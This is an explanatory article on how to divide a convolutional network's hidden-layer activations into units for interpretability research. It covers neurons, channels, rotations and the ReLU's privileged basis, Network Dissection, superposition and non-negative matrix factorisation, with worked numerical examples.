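# Dividing a neural network's activations into units other than neurons and channels

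## The activations of a hidden layer and the ways to divide them

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from examples how to process images. It passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The last layer produces the result, such as a score for each of a thousand classes of object. The layers before the last are called hidden layers, and the numbers they output are called activations. Interpretability research tries to explain how a network gets from the image to the result. A hidden layer may produce a hundred thousand activations for one image, so researchers must first decide which of them, singly or together, to treat as a unit, meaning one thing to explain.

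Most of the evidence on how to choose units comes from image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The most common are the convolutional networks InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), the VGG family and ResNet50. Transformers have replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision since 2021, but the layout of convolutional networks makes the question of how to choose units easy to state.

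### From an image to a cube

Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) work through a small example in the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*. The image is 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. A filter is a 5 × 5 × 3 block of 75 learned weights. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value under it, and adds up the 75 products and a constant. The result is a single number for how well the patch matches the filter. The layer then slides the filter along and repeats the calculation. The filter fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, so it produces a 28 × 28 map. Six filters produce six maps, which stack into a 28 × 28 × 6 block of numbers.

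Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, picture each hidden layer of a vision network as a three-dimensional block of activations, here called the activation cube. A neuron is one cell of the cube and holds the response of one filter, or learned detector, at one place in the image. A channel consists of the responses of one filter at every place. A spatial position consists of the values of all the channels at one place. Many researchers call a whole channel a neuron, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) do in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, an experiment on which units people can recognise.

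The cubes in real networks are much bigger. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes VGG-19, which takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Its filters are 3 × 3, and a one-pixel border of padding keeps each map the same height and width as the layer's input, so only the pooling layers shrink the maps. Each pooling layer keeps the largest value in every 2 × 2 square, which halves the height and width. Four pooling layers come before the last convolutional layer, reducing each side from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and then 14. The last convolutional layer has 512 filters, so its cube contains 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 activations.

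| Slice of the last VGG-19 cube | How many | Numbers in each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron | 100,352 | 1 |
| Channel | 512 | 196 |
| Spatial position | 196 | 512 |

The first layer, with 64 filters at full resolution, has over three million neurons. The activations at a single spatial position can also depend on a large part of the image. Each convolutional layer widens the window of pixels that can affect a neuron, and each pooling step doubles the amount that later convolutional layers add. By the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, the window is 252 pixels across, which is wider than the whole image.

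Each of the three slices has a drawback. A position combines everything the network detects there, such as an ear, some fur and part of a collar. A channel keeps the detectors separate, but a single total for the channel discards where it was active. Single neurons lose no information, but there are far too many of them to read. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* adds that even hundreds of channels can overwhelm a user, and that many channels or positions are so often active together that they are better treated as one unit.

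### Flattening the cube

To look for such regularities with standard mathematics, researchers first turn the cube into a matrix. In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) reshape a cube of height h, width w and c channels into a matrix with h × w rows and c columns. For the VGG-19 layer, that gives 196 rows and 512 columns. Each row holds all the layer's activations at one position, each column holds one channel's activations at every position, and each entry is one neuron's activation. Rows for further images are added underneath, so ten images give a matrix of 1,960 rows.

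Flattening drops the spatial arrangement. Shuffling the rows would not change the patterns that a factorisation finds, because the matrix does not record which positions were neighbours. The row order is easy to store separately, so the results can be reshaped into a map afterwards. The layout also assumes that the 196 positions are repeated measurements of the same 512 quantities, which is reasonable for a convolutional layer because it applies the same filters at every position.

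### Directions, bases and the ReLU

Suppose a layer has only two channels, with activations of 3 and 1 at some position. These activations are the coordinates of the point (3, 1) on a plane with one axis per channel. With 512 channels, the activations are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the activation space.

A direction is a weighted combination of channels. For the point (3, 1), the activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A single channel is also a direction, either (1, 0) or (0, 1). A basis is a set of directions used to express the activations. The network comes with one, the neuron basis, which has one axis per channel. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) are also at right angles and form another basis. They are the original axes rotated by about 53 degrees, and in this basis the same point has the coordinates 2.6 and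 −1.8. No information is lost, because rotating the axes back recovers (3, 1) exactly.

The choice of basis can still determine what an investigator finds. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a toy network with two hidden dimensions. Examined one neuron at a time, the network seems not to contain the variables the investigators are looking for. A change of basis reveals them, with one coordinate equal to the network's first input and the other equal to its second. The negative result came from an arbitrary choice of axes.

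In most convolutional layers, though, the network's axes are not entirely arbitrary because of the activation function. After computing the filter sums, the layer applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Filters have negative as well as positive weights, so the sums can be negative, but the ReLU leaves no negative activations. It acts on each channel separately, so its effect depends on the basis. In the network's own basis, it leaves the point (3, 1) unchanged. In the rotated basis, it changes the coordinate −1.8 to 0, which moves the point to (1.56, 2.08) in the original axes.

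In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a basis of this kind privileged. They contrast it with the basis of a word embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a word. One can apply a random linear transformation to the embedding and undo it in the weights that follow, which leaves an identical model with completely different axes. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the axes, but Elhage and colleagues state that they often don't.

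The absence of negative numbers also depends on using the channel axes. Both channels of (3, 1) are positive, but its rotated coordinates include a negative number. Methods such as non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a matrix by a product of two smaller ones without negative entries, rely on this property.

### What makes a unit active, and what it contributes

A direction is a list of weights, so people need a way to see what it represents. Feature visualisation does this by generating an image. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a method that starts from random noise and uses the network's derivatives to adjust the pixels step by step, so that a chosen neuron, channel or other direction becomes more active. Without constraints, the method produces images full of high-frequency noise that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing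 to a viewer. In practice it needs constraints, such as a penalty on fine-grained noise or small random shifts of the image at each step.

A simpler alternative is to run a dataset through the network and collect the maximally activating images, the ones on which the unit is most active. These are real photographs and show the variety of things that activate the unit. But they mix causes with things that merely accompany the causes, whereas everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation. The two methods correct each other. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, the optimised image for a unit in a middle layer of GoogLeNet seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Further images, optimised to differ from one another, had no eyes and suggested that the unit responds to fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and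 included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

Neither method shows whether the unit matters to the result. Researchers use attribution to estimate how much a unit contributed to an output. The simple version in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* multiplies the activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output rises as the activation rises. If the gradient of the "Labrador" score at the earlier point (3, 1) is 0.5 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2, then channel 1 contributed 1.5 and channel 2 contributed −1, for a total of 0.5. In the rotated basis, the gradients are −0.5 and −1, and the contributions are −1.3 and 1.8. The total is still 0.5, but it is divided differently between the units. Any arbitrariness in the choice of units therefore carries over to the attribution.

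It is also an approximation, because it treats the rest of the network as linear. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that many attribution methods seemed unreliable at the time, and argues that attribution is soundest between adjacent layers, where the mapping is close to linear.

### Shared neurons and spread features

Many channels do not stand for one recognisable thing, which complicates the choice of units. A unit that responds to several unrelated kinds of input is called polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one example, unit 55 of InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation shows whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so the unit is not detecting a subtle resemblance between them. Polysemantic units make a network hard to trace,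 because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions. "Feature" has no agreed definition, but Elhage and colleagues tentatively define it as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to.

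A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at 0.31 along each neighbour. The network has to tolerate or filter out this interference, and storing more features than dimensions is worthwhile only when the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

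People often conflate polysemanticity with superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation of it. If the two-channel example had a cat feature along one rotated axis and a car feature along the other, both channels would vary with both features, even though two channels are enough for two features. A rotation would separate these features cleanly, but no rotation can do so in true superposition, because there are more features than axes. A commenter on the post suggests that a direction that tracked entropy would look polysemantic to anyone who had never studied thermodynamics, since it would rise both when a system warmed up and when two gases mixed.

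Spreading a feature over many neurons is also different from sharing a neuron among many features. A feature can be spread across two channels that no other feature uses, so neither channel is polysemantic. Two features can also share a single channel and use no others. *Zoom In* reports both spreading and sharing in InceptionV1, where layer mixed4c has a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car feature over a number of units that are mainly dog detectors.

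Olah (2023) makes a related distinction in *Distributed Representations*, using coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a network could have one neuron for each of the 16 combinations. It could instead have eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, so that a green square activates two neurons, each with a single meaning. Or it could encode the combinations in binary with four neurons, each shared by many unrelated objects. The binary code is the most compact, but a weighted sum of its neurons cannot in general pick out "square".

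### Four answers

Researchers have proposed four kinds of unit. The oldest is the single neuron or channel, which keeps the network's own axes. Another method factorises the flattened matrix into a handful of groups, each a weighted set of channels and the positions where they are active. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to rebuild the activations from a few directions at a time. They learn a dictionary of directions, which can far outnumber the channels. The most recent proposal uses a block of several directions as the unit, for concepts that vary continuously, such as the orientation of a curve.

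The disagreement among these approaches is partly about whether the network's own axes are special. The ReLU gives a reason to think so, but how closely trained features follow the axes has to be measured. The disagreement is also about which units people can recognise, which experiments with human observers can test, and which units reveal structure in the network. These two questions are separate because a unit may be easy to name and contribute nothing to the output. Some of what a method finds may also be produced by the method itself. For example, a factorisation set to produce ten groups will produce ten even if the layer's activations do not fall into ten groups.

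## The case for single neurons and channels

The practical argument for using channels as units is that they come with the network. A researcher who factorises a layer has to choose the number of groups, and one who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose the size of the dictionary and how heavily to penalise active directions. Different choices give different units. Channels need no fitting, so any two people who open the same copy of VGG-19 find the same 512 channels in its last convolutional layer. Each channel also applies the same filter to every image, so anyone can check its label against new photographs. The network's weights connect channels to channels, so a researcher can see from the weights which detectors feed into which.

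Single neurons have the same advantages, but each neuron detects the same thing as the rest of its channel, only at a particular location. Most research on the network's own axes therefore concerns channels.

Convenience is no reason to expect a channel to mean anything, though. The theoretical reason comes from the activation function.

### Why the ReLU singles out the axes

In a network with no activation function, the architecture gives no reason to prefer one set of axes for the hidden activations over another. If one layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W and the next multiplies the result by a matrix V, the output is VWx. Replacing W with QW, where Q is any rotation, rotates the hidden activations. Replacing V with VQᵀ, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation, cancels the effect on the output, because VQᵀQWx equals VWx.

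A ReLU between the two layers removes this freedom. For example, in a layer with two channels, two images might produce the sums (3, −1) and (1, 0.5) before the ReLU. The ReLU turns them into (3, 0) and (1, 0.5), which later layers can still distinguish. Rotating the sums first, using the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), gives (1, −3) and (1, −0.5), and the ReLU turns both into (1, 0). Later layers then receive the same values for both images, so no choice of V can recover the difference.

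In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which transformations an activation function allows. They looked for matrices A such that applying A before the activation function has the same effect as applying some matrix B after it. Without an activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies. With a ReLU, the only such matrices reorder the channels and multiply each one by a positive number, so they map channel axes onto channel axes. Conversely, Godfrey and colleagues prove that if all of these transformations map a finite set of directions onto itself, the directions must lie along the channel axes.

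They tested the theory on a small five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. They transformed the inputs to one ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. A random rotation reduced accuracy considerably more than a random reordering and rescaling did. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, likewise found that nonlinear networks, unlike linear ones, cannot undo an arbitrary rotation.

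So the axes matter to the computation, but this doesn't yet show that they have meanings. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) try to show that they do in an appendix to *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. Two channels divide the plane of possible sums into four quadrants. The ReLU leaves one quadrant unchanged (both sums positive), reduces one to zero (both negative), and flattens each of the other two onto a single axis. With three channels there are eight regions, of which one is unchanged, one becomes zero, three collapse onto planes and three onto single axes. The appendix's formula for larger numbers of channels does not fit its own three-channel case, but the argument doesn't depend on the formula.

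When an image falls into a region that collapses onto one axis, a single channel carries everything that later layers receive about it from this layer. If many images fall there, that channel has to represent whatever they have in common without help from other channels. Klindt and colleagues therefore predicted that channels that are often active alone should be easier to interpret than those often active along with many others. They tested this on an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, scoring each channel by how similar its five most activating images were to one another. Channels whose activity correlated more strongly with the average activity of the others scored lower.

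This is a correlation in one layer, and the geometric argument is weaker in wide layers. With 512 channels, only 512 of the 2⁵¹² regions leave exactly one channel active. Whether real images land near those regions depends on how sparse the activations are. As Elhage and colleagues argue, the ReLU makes features more likely to line up with the axes, but how much more likely has to be measured.

### Matching channels to labelled concepts

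The standard measurement comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). They assembled a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. People had marked out most of these concepts pixel by pixel. The method treats each channel (which they call a unit) as a detector that outlines one of the concepts.

The method first runs every image through the network and records the channel's activations at every position. It then finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of those activations exceed. For each image, it enlarges the channel's activation map to the size of the annotation and keeps the regions above the threshold as a mask. It then compares the masks with the labelled pixels for each concept using intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both divided by the number in either,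 with each count summed over the dataset.

A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, which is a low threshold. Suppose a channel's masks cover 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 15,000, and 1,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 24,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.042, so the channel counts as a lamp detector even though nine tenths of its mask area lies outside the lamps. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

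If a channel passes for several concepts, such as cats and cars, it receives only the label with the highest score, so the method can't reveal that the channel is polysemantic. It also doesn't count concepts that Broden lacks. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one channel detects, so ten lamp channels add only one. Human raters accepted the method's labels for 71% of the interpretable channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% for labels written by people.

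The detectors a network learns appear to depend on its training task. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, examined a network trained to colour grey photographs. It had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene usually contains many objects. Widening the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 channels also produced many more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added no significant number.

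Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, counted the ImageNet classes among the 100 images that most activated each channel of VGG-16. Channels in deep layers tended to respond to fewer classes than channels in shallow ones. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) labels channels and intervenes on them, and concludes that single channels show how a scene classifier breaks each type of scene down into the visual concepts that matter for recognising it.

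### Random directions and the rotation test

Sensible labels for channels don't show that channels are special, because other directions might have equally sensible labels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they do. They picked single units in the upper layers of networks and collected the images that activated each one most, then did the same for random weighted combinations of units. They used handwritten digits for some networks and ImageNet photographs for AlexNet, an influential early convolutional network. The images for a random combination seemed to have as much in common as the images for a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole rather than in its individual axes.

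If they were right, researchers who label channels could just as well label random directions. Bau and colleagues took this as the default hypothesis, under which interpretable concepts lie in most directions and any set of axes would reveal some. The alternative was that such directions are rare and that training aligns the network's axes with them. Rotating the axes distinguishes the two hypotheses, because the number of concepts they match should stay about the same under the default, though the concepts would differ, and fall under the alternative.

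The test used conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Bau and colleagues drew a random rotation of the layer's 256-dimensional activation space, which has one axis per channel, with every rotation equally likely. They then applied Network Dissection to the rotated axes as if they were channels and found 80% fewer unique detectors than among the original channels.

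They also rotated the layer gradually, using a fractional power Q^α of a full rotation Q, which runs from no rotation at α = 0 to the full rotation at α = 1. The number of unique detectors declined as α increased, so the labels that Network Dissection finds depend on how close the axes are to the network's own.

The rotation destroyed no information. Bau and colleagues applied it after the ReLU, where the next layer's weights can reverse it exactly. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the convolutional layers of a scene-recognition AlexNet and retrained the layers above them from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors dropped in both, and by more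 in the scene network, which had more detectors before rotation.

Zhou and colleagues' comparison of detectors may explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. For most concepts, the best rotated axis was visibly worse than the best channel. For heads, however, the top images for a rotated axis looked highly consistent, and its poorer match was apparent only from the IoU over the whole dataset. A handful of top images shows only a direction's most extreme activations, where even a mixture of many channels may pick out similar pictures. Network Dissection is a much harder test of consistency because it uses the top 0.5% of activations across the dataset.

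Zhou and colleagues also report a result that still needs an explanation. When they trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard range during training, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5% but the number of detectors fell significantly. They guess that the rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. However, batch normalisation treats each channel separately, and the analysis by Godfrey and colleagues indicates that it allows extra rescalings of the channels and no rotations. ResNets, which use batch normalisation throughout, also had the largest number of unique detectors of the architectures that Zhou and colleagues compared.

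### Networks in which rotation does no harm

If the ReLU makes the axes special, the effect of rotation should disappear in a layer without one. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on ImageNet models built from residual blocks. A residual block computes a correction and adds it to its input, so the network carries a running total from block to block. In a ResNet-50, a ReLU follows each addition. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, has no activation function at that point. Godfrey and colleagues also trained a modified ResNet-50 without the ReLU after the addition, which reached 76.1% accuracy. They then rotated the block outputs by increasing amounts and measured the share of axes that passed Network Dissection's threshold.

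| Layer | Activation function on the layer's output | Effect of rotating away from the channels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet conv5 (Bau and colleagues) | ReLU | 80% fewer unique detectors |
| ResNet-50 block output (Godfrey and colleagues) | ReLU | Fewer interpretable axes |
| Modified ResNet-50 block output (Godfrey and colleagues) | None | No decline |
| ConvNeXt block output (Godfrey and colleagues) | None | More interpretable axes |

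The comparison between the two ResNets is the cleanest evidence that the activation function matters, because their architectures differ only in that ReLU. The modified ResNet and ConvNeXt also had far fewer channels that matched a concept. Researchers therefore have no better reason to label channels at the output of a ConvNeXt block than to label random directions.

However, the theory does not explain the increase in ConvNeXt. In a layer with no preferred axes, every basis should match the labelled concepts about equally well, giving a flat line. An increase means the channels matched the concepts less well than random directions did. ConvNeXt is also an imperfect example of a layer without preferred axes, because each of its blocks begins with filters that work on one channel at a time.

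Godfrey and colleagues found a similar increase, which they called surprising, in a convolutional layer inside the ResNets' residual blocks. Their mathematical results don't apply to such layers, because the block's input bypasses them and is added back later. A layer inside a block helps compute a correction to that input, so its channels might be less likely to correspond to whole objects, though nobody has shown that this explains the increase.

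The choice of score may also matter. Bau and colleagues counted different concepts, while Godfrey and colleagues mainly compared the share of axes that match any concept. A layer might have one very strong direction, for sky, that lies close to a single channel. A random rotation would give many axes a little of that direction, and several of them could then be scored as sky detectors. The share of interpretable axes would rise even though no new concept had been detected.

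### Axes that different networks share

Network Dissection depends on a list of human concepts. Another approach compares separately trained networks and needs no such list. If two networks that start from different random weights end up with matching channels, the axes are not an accident of one training run. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) developed early methods for this comparison, matching neurons across networks one to one, one to several, or several to several.

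Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. When they only reordered and rescaled the channels in between, the joined network lost less than 10% in accuracy at all but one layer. When they allowed any linear map, it lost almost no accuracy. This suggests that much of the difference between the two networks, but not all, is in the order and scale of their channels. Brown and colleagues found that even wide networks do not converge to a unique basis, though their bases became more similar when the networks shared the same frozen early layers.

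Rotation tests on pairs of networks suggest that individual channels match better than chance, though not exactly. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, compared convolutional networks with different starting weights, architectures and training images. As they gradually rotated one network's activations, the match between individual channels worsened. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the finding to networks with different learning objectives and to comparisons between networks and brain recordings.

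In a related experiment, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether the shared axes help a network perform its task. They trained 180 small networks to classify CIFAR-10 images while making one layer either as similar as possible to the same layer of a reference network or as different as possible. The similar networks were significantly more accurate whichever layer was constrained, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. That fits the idea that some axes work better with a ReLU. But the similarity measure also reflects what the layer represents as a whole, so the networks that had to differ may have lost useful information along with the axes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

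*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests the activation function's role more directly by measuring whether activations cluster around particular directions, including in networks whose activation functions favour directions other than the neuron axes. The activations cluster around whichever directions the function favours. This suggests that alignment with neurons is a by-product of applying the function to one neuron at a time. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical reason for shared axes, with a theorem that the smallest networks that solve a sufficiently hard task must have the same axes. Trained networks are generally much larger than necessary, so it is unclear how far the theorem applies to them.

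The activation function may not be the only cause. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran rotation tests on the residual stream of 12 language models. The residual stream is a running total like the one in a ResNet, and no activation function acts on it channel by channel. They took each axis of one model, found the axis of another model that correlated with it best on some sentences, and measured the correlation on other sentences. The average was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This small gap appeared in all 12 pairs of models. In a separate comparison of models at successive stages of training, the gap started close to zero and grew. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the size of each weight's update separately and so treats the axes differently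 from other directions.

### Better directions than the channels

All of these experiments compare the network's axes with random ones, which are a weak baseline. A random direction in a 256-dimensional space gives each channel a weight of about 1/16, positive or negative, so it mixes nearly everything the layer detects. Suppose the layer represented dogs perfectly along a direction that combined five channels. After a random rotation, even the closest of the 256 new axes would typically lie nearly 80 degrees from that direction. The number of detectors would fall, as it did in AlexNet, even though the dog direction was better than any channel. Bau and colleagues themselves note that a concept often lines up with a combination of several channels.

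De Varda and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by also using optimisation to find the rotation whose axes matched the target most closely, then testing it on data not used in the search. The targets were other language models, brain recordings and linguistic features such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The best rotation beat the models' own axes for all 12 models on every target, mostly by a wide margin. The axes of language models are therefore better than random axes but much worse than the best available. Citing further work by Khosla and others, De Varda and colleagues add that the axes of convolutional vision networks come much closer to the optimum. That is a stronger argument for channels than any comparison with random directions, although it concerns agreement between systems rather than with human concepts.

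Even the best rotation supplies only as many directions as there are channels, all at right angles, which is too few if the layer stores features in superposition. Klindt and colleagues dropped the right-angle requirement by grouping the activations of their ResNet50 layer into clusters of similar images and using the centre of each cluster as a direction. These directions scored higher than the channels on the similarity of their top images, whether there were 128, 256 or 512 of them.

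The score is somewhat biased toward clusters, since a method that groups similar activations is likely to find directions whose top images resemble each other. Clusters also outscored channels in an untrained network, so part of their advantage comes from the images and the architecture rather than training.

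## Groups computed for one image

Some combinations of channels match concepts better than any single channel does, but a layer with 512 channels has too many combinations to examine individually. One way to narrow them down is to find which channels are active together in a single photograph, and where. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposed this in 2018, after both positions and channels had caused problems as units in its interactive diagrams of GoogLeNet.

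### Why the natural slices fall short

The diagrams that divided the activation cube by position showed how much each position contributed to each of the 1,000 output classes. A user could see that one patch of the picture raised the score for "Labrador retriever", but not whether the ear or the fur in that patch was responsible.

The diagrams by channel could show that a floppy-ear detector raised the Labrador score, but users had to open a separate heat map for each channel to see where it had responded. Many other channels each affected the score slightly, and the researchers thought a person would need hours to understand them. Switching to single neurons would have made this far worse.

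Much of this detail is redundant. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ slightly in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they respond to. A photograph of a spaniel might activate all of them at the same few positions, and reading them one by one does little to explain why the network chose its label. Other channels hardly respond to the photograph at all. The researchers therefore proposed treating channels and positions that are active together as one unit, here called a group.

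This argument is mainly about how much people can take in. It doesn't show that the network uses the channels in a group together, since two channels can be active in the same places but have opposite effects on the output.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

To find the groups, the researchers flattened the cube into a matrix A, with one row per position and one column per channel, and applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The user chooses the number of groups. NMF then looks for the two smaller matrices, H and W, that minimise

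‖A − HW‖², with H ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and those of HW, when neither factor may contain a negative number.

Each group consists of one row of W and one column of H. The row lists how much of each channel the group contains. The column gives the group's strength at each position and can be reshaped into a heat map. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, six groups take 6 × (512 + 196) = 4,248 numbers, compared with 100,352 for the original activations.

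Suppose a layer has three channels, which respond to floppy ears, fur and whiskers, and an image has five positions. The last two columns of the table are the matrix H that NMF should find.

| Position | Floppy ears | Fur | Whiskers | Strength of group 1 | Strength of group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
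| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Group 1 has the recipe (2, 1, 0), which is floppy ears with some fur, presumably a dog. Group 2 has the recipe (0, 1, 3), which is whiskers with some fur, presumably a cat. Position 4 contains twice the cat recipe, (0, 2, 6). Position 5, where the animals overlap, contains the sum of the two recipes, (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3). The two groups reproduce all 15 activations exactly.

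Slicing by channel or by position can't separate the dog from the cat. The fur channel's values are 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 down the column, which don't distinguish dog fur from cat fur, and position 5 mixes the two animals. NMF divides the fur activation of 2 at position 5 into 1 for the dog and 1 for the cat. One neuron can therefore belong partly to two groups, so a group is not simply a set of neurons.

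The example favors channels more than a real layer would, because the ear and whisker channels happen to trace the dog and the cat correctly by themselves. Even here, someone reading individual channels could not assign the fur to either animal.

### Computing the two factors

The best-known way to compute H and W comes from Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. They put each data point in a column instead of a row, which swaps the roles of the two letters. With positions in rows, their rules are

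H ← H × (AWᵀ) / (HWWᵀ)

W ← W × (HᵀA) / (HᵀHW)

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix, and the multiplication by H or W and the division work entry by entry. The algorithm starts from positive numbers, usually random ones, and alternates between the two rules until the error stops falling.

In the rule for H, the top of the fraction measures how well a group's recipe matches the actual activations at a position, and the bottom measures how well it matches the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too little of the recipe, the fraction is above 1 and the group's strength rises. If it contains too much, the strength falls.

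Position 1 of the example has activations (4, 2, 0). If the algorithm already has the right recipes but starts with a strength of 1 for both groups, the reconstruction is (2, 2, 3) and the squared error is 13. For the dog group, the fraction is 10/6, so the strength rises to 1.67. For the cat group, it is 2/11, so the strength falls to 0.18. The error is now 0.76. A second update gives strengths of 1.96 and 0.10 and an error of 0.11, and further updates approach the correct strengths of 2 and 0.

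Cho (2025), in *Lee and Seung (2000)’s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, derives the rules from gradient descent, which moves each number a small step in the direction that reduces the error. For an entry of H, half the squared error has the gradient (HWWᵀ) − (AWᵀ). Ordinary gradient descent subtracts a fixed multiple of this gradient, which could make the entry negative. Lee and Seung instead give every entry its own step size, H / (HWWᵀ). The subtraction then cancels the old value of H and leaves H × (AWᵀ) / (HWWᵀ), which can't be negative because it contains only products and quotients of non-negative numbers. Cho points out that an entry that is zero stays zero, so the starting numbers must be positive.

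Lee and Seung prove that these steps never increase the error, which isn't obvious because the steps are not small. They construct a second function that equals the error at the current values of H and is at least as large everywhere else. The update moves H to the minimum of this second function. The new error is at most that minimum, and the minimum is at most the old error because the two functions were equal before the update.

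The proof doesn't guarantee the best possible factorisation. With either W or H fixed, any local minimum of the error is also a global minimum, but when both vary, the error can have local minima that are not global. Different starting values can therefore lead to different groups.

### What negative numbers would change

The most common alternative is principal component analysis (PCA). It usually subtracts each channel's average, then finds the direction along which the activations vary most. Each later direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones and captures the most remaining variation. A direction's weights and its strengths at each position can both be negative.

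For the example above, the averages are 1.6, 1.6 and 2.4. The first component is about (−0.51, 0.03, 0.86) and accounts for 88% of the variation, and the second is about (0.74, 0.51, 0.43). Together with the averages, they reproduce the activations exactly, as the two NMF groups do. The first component is roughly whiskers minus floppy ears, with a strength of −3.3 at position 1 and 3.9 at position 4. At position 5, where both animals are present, the whiskers and floppy ears nearly cancel, and the strength is 0.3. The second component contains some of everything, so neither component represents just a dog or just a cat.

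Position 1 has no whisker activation. In PCA, that zero is the sum of 2.40 from the average, 0.41 from the second component and −2.81 from the first. NMF can't cancel contributions this way because they are all zero or more. They can only add up to zero if each one is zero, so the group with whiskers in its recipe must be absent from position 1. This is why non-negative groups tend to have maps that are at or near zero in many positions, and recipes that look like parts of a scene.

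Clustering methods such as k-means have the opposite problem. They assign each position to exactly one cluster, so position 5 would have to count as dog or cat, or get its own cluster.

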